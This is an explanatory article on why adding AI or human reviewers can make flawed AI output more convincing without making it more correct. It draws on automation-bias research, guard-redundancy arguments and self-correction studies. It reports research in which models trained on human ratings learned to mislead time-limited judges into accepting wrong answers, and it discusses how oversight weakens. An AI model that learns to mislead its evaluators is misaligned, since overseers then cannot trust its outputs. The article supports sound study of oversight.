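# When adding a reviewer makes flawed AI output more convincing but not more correct

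## What a review stage is and how it can mislead

A review stage is any step between a draft and its use in which a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) system criticises, revises or approves the draft. Organisations add these steps because AI output contains errors, and a second look often finds some of them. But a reviewer can also miss an error while improving the text around it. The next reader then has a better-written text, a record that someone checked it, and less reason to check it again. Evidence from computer science, psychology, aviation and medicine shows that review can help and that it can mislead.

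This can go wrong even when nobody does anything strange. Suppose a company uses an AI system to summarise a long supply contract. The contract lets the company cancel until 31 March, but the summary gives the deadline as 31 May, halfway through a dense paragraph. A second AI system is given the summary, without the contract, and told to criticise it. It comments that the structure is hard to follow and that the key terms belong at the top. The first system rewrites the summary with headings and a box of key dates that still lists the deadline as 31 May. A manager reads the new version, finds it clear and approves it. A colleague who relies on it and plans to cancel in April will be too late.

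"Review" covers three separate things here. The second system's comment was a critique, which names faults. The rewrite was a revision, which changes the text. The manager's sign-off was an approval, which declares the text fit for use. The critique correctly identified the bad structure, the revision fixed it, and the manager was right that the result was clear. But nobody compared the summary with the contract, so nobody checked the date.

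The summary gained polish, meaning an improvement in wording, structure or framing that leaves correctness unchanged. A box of key dates makes a correct summary quicker to use, and it would even make the wrong date easier to catch for someone checking it against the contract. But polish misleads readers when they take it as a sign that the facts are right.

### What it means for a model to review text

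The AI systems in the example are language models, which are programs that compute which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. They produce whole answers by adding a likely piece and repeating the step. They learn to do this by training on an enormous amount of writing. Many current systems can also search documents or run programs, which lets them compare a statement with something outside the text. Whether a particular review uses these abilities depends on how someone set it up.

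Developers usually train the model further on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a sample of outputs, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings, since paying people to rate millions of outputs would cost too much. Developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the second model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that can differ: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the second model gives it. The training optimises only the score. It improves correctness as far as raters can recognise it, but where raters tend to approve long or assertive answers without checking them carefully, it can also make the model's answers longer and more assertive.

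In a review stage, someone gives one model's output to a second model with an instruction such as "list the errors", and treats the reply as a critique or a verdict. The two can be the same model run twice. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used a very simple review stage. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a trivia question and the answer it had already produced, asked whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "true".

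The reviewing model can use only its input and what it learned in training. In the contract example, nothing in the critic's input conflicted with 31 May, but the poor structure was visible, so the critic was likely to comment on structure. A person given the same summary without the contract would have been in the same position.

### Being right, being believed and being told apart

Judging a review stage requires keeping three quantities separate. Accuracy is how often the output is correct, belief is how strongly the reader thinks it is correct, and discrimination is how well the reader tells correct outputs from flawed ones.

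Belief and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose that 80 of 100 summaries are correct, and a reader gives each one an 80% chance of being correct. The reader's belief is right on average, but they can't tell which 20 summaries are wrong, so they don't know which ones to check. A review stage is useful if it raises accuracy or discrimination. If it raises only belief, it leaves the reader worse off, because they are now less suspicious of the same errors.

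People can become more confident in an answer without the answer becoming more accurate. In one of their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people questions with a model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They kept the answer to each question the same and varied what came with it. Some participants saw a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some a short one, and some only the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations produced higher confidence, even though the answers were identical. The researchers also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, by calculating how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who saw long explanations reached 54% and people who saw only the bare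 phrase reached 57%, but the statistical test favoured no real difference between them.

This experiment had no reviewer. The extra words came from changing the model's instructions, so the result shows how added text affects readers but is not direct evidence about critics or approvals. The models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are also well out of date, and most participants had little knowledge of their own to check the explanations against. Still, a revision that only adds explanation changes a text in much the same way.

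From the same data, Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared with answers the model had given a low probability. In those cases, people were noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So rewording can help readers, provided the new words carry information about which answers are doubtful.

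Training on human ratings can further widen the gap between how often people believe an output is correct and how often it is. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models this way, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then judged the outputs, with a limit of three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. Across three versions of the experiment, the share of outputs judged correct rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. The judges also made more mistakes than they had with the models before this training, so they had become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

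### The four outcomes of a check

An approval is a yes-or-no decision about an output that is either correct or flawed, which gives four possible results.

| | The reviewer accepts it | The reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The output is flawed** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Accepting the contract summary was a false acceptance, meaning that the reviewer judged a flawed output correct. If the summary had given the right date but the manager had misread the contract and sent the summary back, that would have been a false rejection, a correct output judged flawed. False rejections also do harm, because they waste time and can lead to a revision that introduces an error.

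A reviewer can avoid every false rejection by approving all drafts, or every false acceptance by approving none. The share of drafts a reviewer approves therefore reveals very little about the reviewer. One has to know how often the reviewer accepts flawed drafts, which requires someone to establish, independently of the review, which drafts are flawed.

Wen and colleagues could do this because their questions had known answers and their programs had to pass a prepared set of tests. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after the training, false acceptances rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions in one version of the experiment, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. Laziness does not seem to explain the rise, since judges of the reading questions used their full three minutes in both cases, and judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work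 and wrote slightly more tests for it. When the researchers trained a model on correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### Why people add reviewers

There are strong reasons to add a reviewer. Authors rereading their own work see what they meant to write, and a second reader doesn't have that problem. Checking is also often much easier than producing. Summarising a long contract takes a lot of work, but checking one date in the summary against the relevant clause takes a minute. People may take more care when they expect their work to be checked, and requiring approval gives the organisation someone who is accountable for the result.

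In *Automation*, a report for NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, Skitka gave reasons to expect that a second crew member would help. Two people watching the same instruments should have roughly double the chance of spotting a problem that an automated aid has missed. Even a colleague who spots nothing might help, because people often perform better in company than alone. But Skitka also noted that other people distract, and that people who share responsibility for a task tend to put less effort into it, which psychologists call social loafing. In Skitka's test, the second crew member made no measurable difference.

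A machine can also be a useful reviewer. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct computer alerts cut errors in simulated medical prescribing by 58.8%, although incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. In the true-or-false check that Steyvers and colleagues ran on GPT-4o, the model gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 59% of the time. The check therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong that was missing from the explanations.

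### Automation bias

The best-known account of how a helpful check can turn harmful comes from aviation. By around 1990, US accident investigators had named improper use of checklists as a factor in several crashes, and one proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that tracked skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warned that such systems might solve some problems and create others. They ran a simulation in which pilots handled an engine fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning, and that 75% of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

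Later in the decade, Mosier, Skitka and their co-workers called the tendency behind such errors automation bias. It means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself or, in their 1998 definition, using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divided the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite available information that contradicts it, as the pilots did with the engine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

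Both errors can occur with the contract. A colleague who copies 31 May from the box of key dates into the company calendar, without checking the contract in the same folder, commits an error of commission. A manager who trusts the dates because the critic reviewed the whole summary and didn't object to them commits an error of omission. The second error is a particular risk with critique, because a reader given a list of faults is inclined to treat everything else as sound.

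Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never looks at the evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which the person looks at it and follows the machine anyway. The two need different remedies. A manager who leaves the contract closed needs a reason to open it. Telling a manager to check more carefully would not help if that manager has already opened the contract, seen 31 March and concluded that the AI must have found an amendment somewhere. Jovchevski and colleagues also limit the term to cases where the person could reasonably have obtained the contrary evidence. An employee who has no access to the contract, or who has to approve hundreds of summaries a day, may make the same mistake without being biased.

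People who have seen an algorithm err sometimes make the opposite mistake and refuse its advice even when it does better than they do, which adds to the false rejections in the table. But when an organisation treats a system as infallible, the damage can be severe. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people who relied on the system had substantial evidence of its errors but still found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

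### Legitimation

An approval also affects people who never read the text. A customer, a court or a regulator may learn only that a person reviewed the decision, and find that reassuring. Legitimation is making an output or a decision look properly checked, whether or not the check could have found its errors. People can do this in good faith, as the manager in the example did.

*Humanwashing* (2026) describes a regulation that left out systems in which a person played a role. An organisation could therefore gain by stating that its system had a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in each decision, without explaining what that person did. Even when an organisation intends the review seriously, too much work can make it superficial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every decision as the strongest form of human control and also the slowest,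 and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when too many decisions arrive.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep control in place while weakening it, and proposes examining whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. The manager who approved the contract summary had the authority to change the outcome, but a log of the approval would record the same name and time whether or not the manager had opened the contract.

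## The arithmetic of adding a reviewer

Whether a review stage helps depends on how a few rates combine. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are correct and 20 are flawed, and a reviewer approves 95% of the correct drafts and 60% of the flawed ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **Flawed** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Of the 88 approved drafts, 76 (86%) are correct. A randomly chosen draft had an 80% chance of being correct before the review, so approval raises that chance by about six percentage points. Rejection is more informative, since only 4 of the 12 rejected drafts are correct. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI reasoning, uses this gap between approved and rejected outputs to judge whether checking contributes anything. If the reviewer had approved 60% of the correct drafts and 60% of the flawed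 ones, 80% of the approved drafts would be correct, the same as before the review, and approval would provide no information about correctness.

The reader of an approved draft doesn't see this table and has to guess how strict the reviewer is. A reader who thinks the reviewer passes only 10% of flawed drafts expects 2 of 78 approved drafts to be flawed, and so gives each one a 97% chance of being correct. Adding the reviewer has raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, but it has raised this reader's confidence from 80% to 97%. The reader would probably not notice the mistake from the number of approvals, because 88 instead of 78 looks like a good batch.

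Sending rejected drafts back doesn't remove this limit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) considers a system that keeps producing new answers until a reviewer accepts one. The share of correct final answers then approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 86% here. The company needs better drafts or a better reviewer to exceed that.

### When the reader checks less

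Readers also check drafts themselves. Suppose that without a reviewer, the reader catches half of the 20 flawed drafts, so 10 get used. If the reviewer removes 8 and the reader still catches half of the remaining 12, only 6 get used. But if the reviewer's approval makes the reader relax and catch just 10% of those 12, an average of 10.8 get used, slightly more than without a reviewer.

The reader's break-even catch rate, c, is the rate at which equally many flawed drafts get through with or without the reviewer. Solving 12 × (1 − c) = 10 gives a c of one in six, or about 17%. More generally, if the reader working alone misses a share m of the flaws and the reviewer approves a share b of them, the break-even rate is 1 − m/b. When b is smaller than m, this rate is negative, and the reader could stop checking without letting through more flaws than when working alone. For example, a reviewer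 who approved only 40% of the flawed drafts would let through 8 even if nobody read them again, compared with 10 for the reader alone. The reader's lost effort can therefore outweigh the reviewer's work only when the reviewer catches fewer flaws than the reader did alone.

This count assumes the company throws rejected drafts away. If it replaces them until it has 100 approved drafts, 13.6 of those will be flawed, and the reader has to catch about 27% of the flawed drafts to bring the number back down to 10.

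### When checking less is reasonable

Checking less after an approval can make sense, because checking takes time too. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a person should check a draft to minimise the total time everyone spends, including time spent later on errors that got through. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of missing the error. At some point, another minute of checking can be expected to save less than a minute later.

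In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking should stop once the chance of a missed error falls to 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. A person who knows the true error rate stops at that level whether 30% of the drafts were flawed or 5%. Better drafts let this person finish sooner, but just as many errors get through, until the drafts are so good that checking them isn't worth the time. Adding a reviewer before such a reader has the same effect, so the reviewer's main benefit in this model is to save time.

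A reader who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m stops checking too early and, if they check at all, lets through m times as many errors. If κ is the average time needed to find an error, the total loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. With a tenfold underestimate and the numbers above, the reader appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but actually loses 33.5. The reader who gave approved drafts a 97% chance of being correct expected 2.6% of them to be flawed, when the true figure was 13.6%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.3. The formula depends on the assumption about search, but Lijo proves that for any pattern of search, a lower estimate never leads to more checking or to fewer missed errors.

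Lijo also tested this with AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs written by Claude Haiku 5.5, each with nine figures from company filings. Lijo put one wrong figure into 30% of the briefs and gave the reviewer a tool that showed one line of a filing at a time. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate of 30%, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

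The model was just as good at recognising an error when it looked. It corrected the wrong figure in every review where it opened a line that exposed the error. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified but then looked nothing up.

However, the model was right to skip the check given the information it had. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs were flawed. The test shows how badly a false error rate can mislead a reviewer that follows its instructions. It used one model and planted errors, and it didn't measure how much less careful people become when they see an approval.

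### When revision lowers accuracy

A reviewer who can change the text can also introduce errors. Let a be the share of drafts that are correct, f the fix rate (the share of flawed drafts that revision turns right) and r the regression rate (the share of correct drafts that revision turns wrong). After revision, the share that is correct is

a + (1 − a)f − ar

The second term is the gain from fixes and the third is the loss from regressions. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and points out that final accuracy alone does not reveal either. A reviser that fixes many drafts and spoils as many has the same final accuracy as one that does nothing.

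Suppose a reviser fixes 30% of flawed drafts and spoils 5% of correct ones. In a batch of 100 drafts with 80 correct, it fixes 6 and spoils 4, which raises the number correct to 82. If 90 are correct to begin with, it fixes 3 and spoils 4.5 on average, which lowers the number to 88.5. The reviser's rates are the same in both cases, but the second batch has fewer flawed drafts to fix and more correct ones to spoil.

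Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)f is greater than ar, or equivalently a < f/(f + r). For this reviser the threshold is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) gives the same condition as a ratio for questions with two possible answers, where changing a wrong answer always fixes it. For revision to help at 80% accuracy, a model has to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and at 90% more than nine times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that strong models are most at risk of losing accuracy through revision because they already answer most questions correctly. So if a company adds a revision step when its drafts are poor, the same step can become harmful after the company switches to a better model. Net losses occur in practice. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, five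 models that revised their own answers worsened 342 and improved 233.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy toward the same threshold, f/(f + r), wherever it started. With the reviser above, the batch that starts at 80% rises to 82.0% and then 83.3%, the batch that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% and then 87.5%, and both end up near 86%. Assuming constant rates is probably too generous, because the early rounds would fix the easy flaws and leave the hard ones.

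### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious remedy for a weak first one. If two checkers each miss 40% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss the same flaw only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If they miss exactly the same flaws, both miss 40% and the second checker adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. With miss rates p and q and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the chance that both miss is

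pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For the two checkers above, that comes to 16% plus 24% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 28%. A related formula gives the number of independent checkers equivalent to a panel of n: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, this number stays below two, however large the panel.

Checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each checker then misses 40% overall. Even if the checkers work independently on every flaw, 25% of the flaws get past both, compared with 16% if all flaws were equally hard to see. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may also share other weaknesses. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third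 of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. If three reviewers each approve 60% of flawed drafts, a majority vote will approve 65% of them, even if the reviewers' judgements are independent. Majority voting amplifies the error when each reviewer is wrong about flawed drafts more than half the time. Requiring all three to approve cuts false acceptances to 22%, but would raise the share of correct drafts rejected from 5% with one reviewer to 14%.

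Shared blind spots can make a reviewer useless, but they can't by themselves increase the number of flawed drafts that get through. In the worked example, the reader alone misses 10 flawed drafts. If the reader keeps checking as carefully as before, any flawed draft that gets past both the reviewer and the reader is one of those 10. The number can rise to 10.8 only if the reader checks less carefully or someone adds new errors.

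### Sagan's argument about guards

The same problem has come up in nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

One was common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every safeguard at once. *With safety and security, more can be less*, by the design researcher Don Norman (2004), describes a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, where an accident cut every one. An extra component can also add a new danger. A second engine protects an aircraft against engine failure but can itself catch fire, and an extra guard might help the attackers. Sagan and Matthew Bunn's later *A Worst Practices Guide to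 Insider Threats* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences) cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The closest equivalent in a review stage is a revision that introduces an error.

Sagan's second reason was shirking, which is social loafing among guards. Norman applied this idea to people who check work. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers contributed to the crash, but that is only a guess. A blind spot shared by all the reviewers would explain it equally well.

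The third was overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the system seems safer. A company might start giving its AI system contracts it would once have sent to a lawyer, because a reviewer now checks the summaries.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the argument about shirking depends heavily on how fast effort falls. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95 for each added guard instead. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, and the guards succeed or fail independently, the three assumptions give these chances of success:

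| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the multiplying versions more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think effectiveness collapses at six. Bunn also named effects that work in the other direction. A larger force can require that nobody does a critical task alone, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away.

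Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer, and the results supported only part of the argument. The simulated site has 8 guards and needs 10, and its managers hire until they believe it is secure. With no side effects, this worked. With common-mode error, the force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it, infiltrators got in, and security fell. The managers responded by hiring even more guards, which made the problem worse. Shirking alone wasted guards but caused no lasting fall in security. Combined with common-mode error, it deepened the damage. Overcompensation alone didn't backfire either, but it left so little margin that infiltration could easily make the site insecure.

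The result for shirking depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions that a guard's effectiveness falls to 0.7 when there are 20% more guards than needed and levels off at 0.55 when there are twice as many. If 10 guards are needed, 12 do the work of 8.4 making a full effort, and 20 do the work of 11. The simulated managers make up the loss because they keep hiring, but a company that adds only one reviewer could be left with weaker review than before.

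Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived the loss of effort from people's incentives and found that shirking alone can make a larger team less reliable. In Cheng's model, each checker weighs the effort of staying alert against a punishment that everyone receives if an error gets through. Each added checker leads the others to try less. If the effort required drops steeply as soon as checkers become slightly less alert, they don't ease off far and the larger team still misses fewer errors, but if it drops slowly, they ease off so much that the larger team misses more. On the border between these cases, every halving of a checker's miss rate takes the same extra effort, as in Lijo's model of search, and Cheng's equations imply that the number of checkers makes no difference.

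### Where the rates come from

These calculations show that a reviewer who removes 40% of the flaws may still leave more of them in use than if there were no reviewer. They can't show how often this happens, because that depends on the rates used in them, which someone needs to measure. In the worked example, lowering the reviewer's false acceptance rate from 60% to 45% makes that outcome impossible, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either rate.

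A reviewer's average error rate can also mislead, even when it is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that AI reviewers of software fixes were more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. Predictions were off by 2.7 percentage points when they used a separate error rate for each problem, and by 5.4 when they used one average rate. A company that measures its reviewer on one mix of documents can't assume the same rate will hold for another mix.

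Bunn pointed out in 2004 that there was no public data on how strongly shirking and the other effects operate in guard forces of different sizes. In a panel discussion transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had been fairly theoretical and had made them both realise that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

A 1983 US handbook gives nuclear safety analysts a formula for the chance that a second human action fails after a first one has failed. The formula is the same kind as the one for joint misses, with "low", "moderate" and "high" dependence set at 5%, 14% and 50%. If a second checker would normally miss 40% of flaws, the chance of missing a flaw that the first one missed is then 43%, 49% or 70%. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook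 set these percentages without supporting evidence and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made first estimates from students operating a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, though each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed.

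## Tests of AI models reviewing their own and each other's work

Researchers can measure fix and regression rates by giving models problems with known answers and comparing their answers before and after review. Most of these tests use mathematics, logic puzzles or short programs, because a computer can score the results. Nobody relies on the answers, so the tests measure how review affects accuracy but not whether it makes people more likely to believe the answers.

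### Models that check their own answers

When a model reviews its own draft without new information, such as search results or test results, researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) traces a disagreement about it to 2023. That year, a method called Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output, seemed to improve answers in some cases. But Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when they had to correct themselves without help. Critics also noticed that some of the reported gains came from experiments that used the known right answers during revision, so the model revised only its wrong answers and couldn't spoil a right one.

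Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out long working before they answer, and often recheck their answers as they go. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight such models. They used a separate model to mark every point where the working reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% of rechecks corrected a wrong answer.

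A check should confirm an answer that is right, so the 90% confirmation rate doesn't prove that the checks were poor. The effect on accuracy is stronger evidence, because the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of a model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find.

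Rechecks may help more in training data than when a model is answering questions. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on the solutions with the most rechecks gave about 4 points more accuracy than training on those with the fewest. Almost all of that gain came from better first answers, and 0.3 points came from better rechecking.

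*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025) reported much larger gains. It compared several correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each and averaged the results over a range of models. Self-Refine raised the average score from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition mathematics, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the models in this benchmark were not reasoning models, so a second pass let them do reasoning that a reasoning model would already have done. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from a reasoning model to check its work, stayed close to its original scores. The initial GPQA score was also oddly low, since guessing among the usual four options would score 25%. Some first answers may have failed for reasons that any second attempt would have fixed.

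Outside information made a large difference to Reflexion, one of the methods designed to use external tools. Reflexion raised the average score on school mathematics problems by 3.4 points with the tools, but lowered it by 18.8 points when Tie and colleagues took them away.

### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Stav and colleagues chose tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. In one, the model gets a logic formula and has to find a combination of true and false values that satisfies every clause. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. Another task used BBEH, a varied set of difficult reasoning questions, some of which are much harder to check. Their counts for the formulas and for the multiple-choice part of BBEH give these fix and regression rates:

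| Model | Formulas: fix rate | Formulas: regression rate | BBEH: fix rate | BBEH: regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

Every model improved on the formulas, by as much as 30 percentage points. On the BBEH questions, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku were more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Their accuracy fell by only about a point because few of their first answers were right.

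Two AI judges scored each type of question in BBEH on how easily a model could check an answer and how much reasoning the question required. Both scores correlated positively with gains from revision, at 0.65 and 0.54 respectively. Models gained little or nothing on question types that scored low on both, such as recommending a film.

When a task has no clearly right answer, a model may replace its first attempt whether or not it needs replacing. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns when told to reconsider, and its score fell. The other four models tested scored slightly higher after reconsidering.

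*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports a similar split between tasks across 29 models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, but for only 10 of 28 on arithmetic problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. A model can redo a calculation, but with a yes-or-no question about a text it can only reread the text and possibly change its answer. All five wordings tested for requesting revisions of the yes-or-no answers lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger encouragement to switch made more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

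Revision can raise a model's score substantially while also making many correct answers wrong. The arithmetic score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 17% to 43% after revision. Revision fixed 381 wrong answers but introduced errors into 44 correct ones, or 19% of the answers the model had originally got right.

Spotting an error and fixing it also seem to be partly separate abilities. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, perhaps by solving some problems again from scratch without noticing the mistake. These models are old, and Li measured recognition only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% on recognition.

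### Errors that seem to come from someone else

How often a model points out an error also depends on where the error appears to come from. Chat models receive text with labels that mark each part as coming from the user, a software tool, stored notes or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They kept the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also added an exact copy of the claim under a different label.

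Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 17% of the arithmetic tasks when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70% when a copy appeared as stored memory. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate rose from 0% to 87%. A new label significantly increased explicit rejections in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and type of task.

A second copy of the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, so the attention drawn by repetition doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Setting the copy apart with brackets or a plain tag raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, so part of the effect comes from presenting the claim as a separate item. With only a general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen rejected the claim in just 3% of tasks.

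Although the new label produced better critiques, the final answers did not clearly improve. Their accuracy rose or fell by at most 17 points, which could be chance with 30 tasks per test. In many cases the model had already recalculated the right value and used it without mentioning the mistake.

Telling a model to trust the source can also remove the benefit. By default, Qwen adopted a false claim from stored memory in 3% of tasks. After Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate rose to 70%.

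### One model reviewing another's code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether giving a draft to a different model avoids the weaknesses of self-review. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems published after the models were trained. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, and hidden tests scored the result.

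| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

Both reviewers improved GPT-5.5's drafts, and GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse. All three changes were statistically significant. The two mixed pairs produced 104 and 96 correct programs, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that either order gives better final programs.

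Claude's drafts left only 10 errors to fix and 106 correct programs to spoil, which explains part of the loss. But GPT-5.5 also reviewed Claude's drafts less accurately than its own, where it fixed 64% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the correct programs. At those rates, it would have fixed about six of Claude's programs and spoiled about eight, but it fixed three and spoiled 13. Claude's remaining errors may have been harder to find, and GPT-5.5 may have misread solutions that it would not have written itself. With numbers this small, chance may also have played a part.

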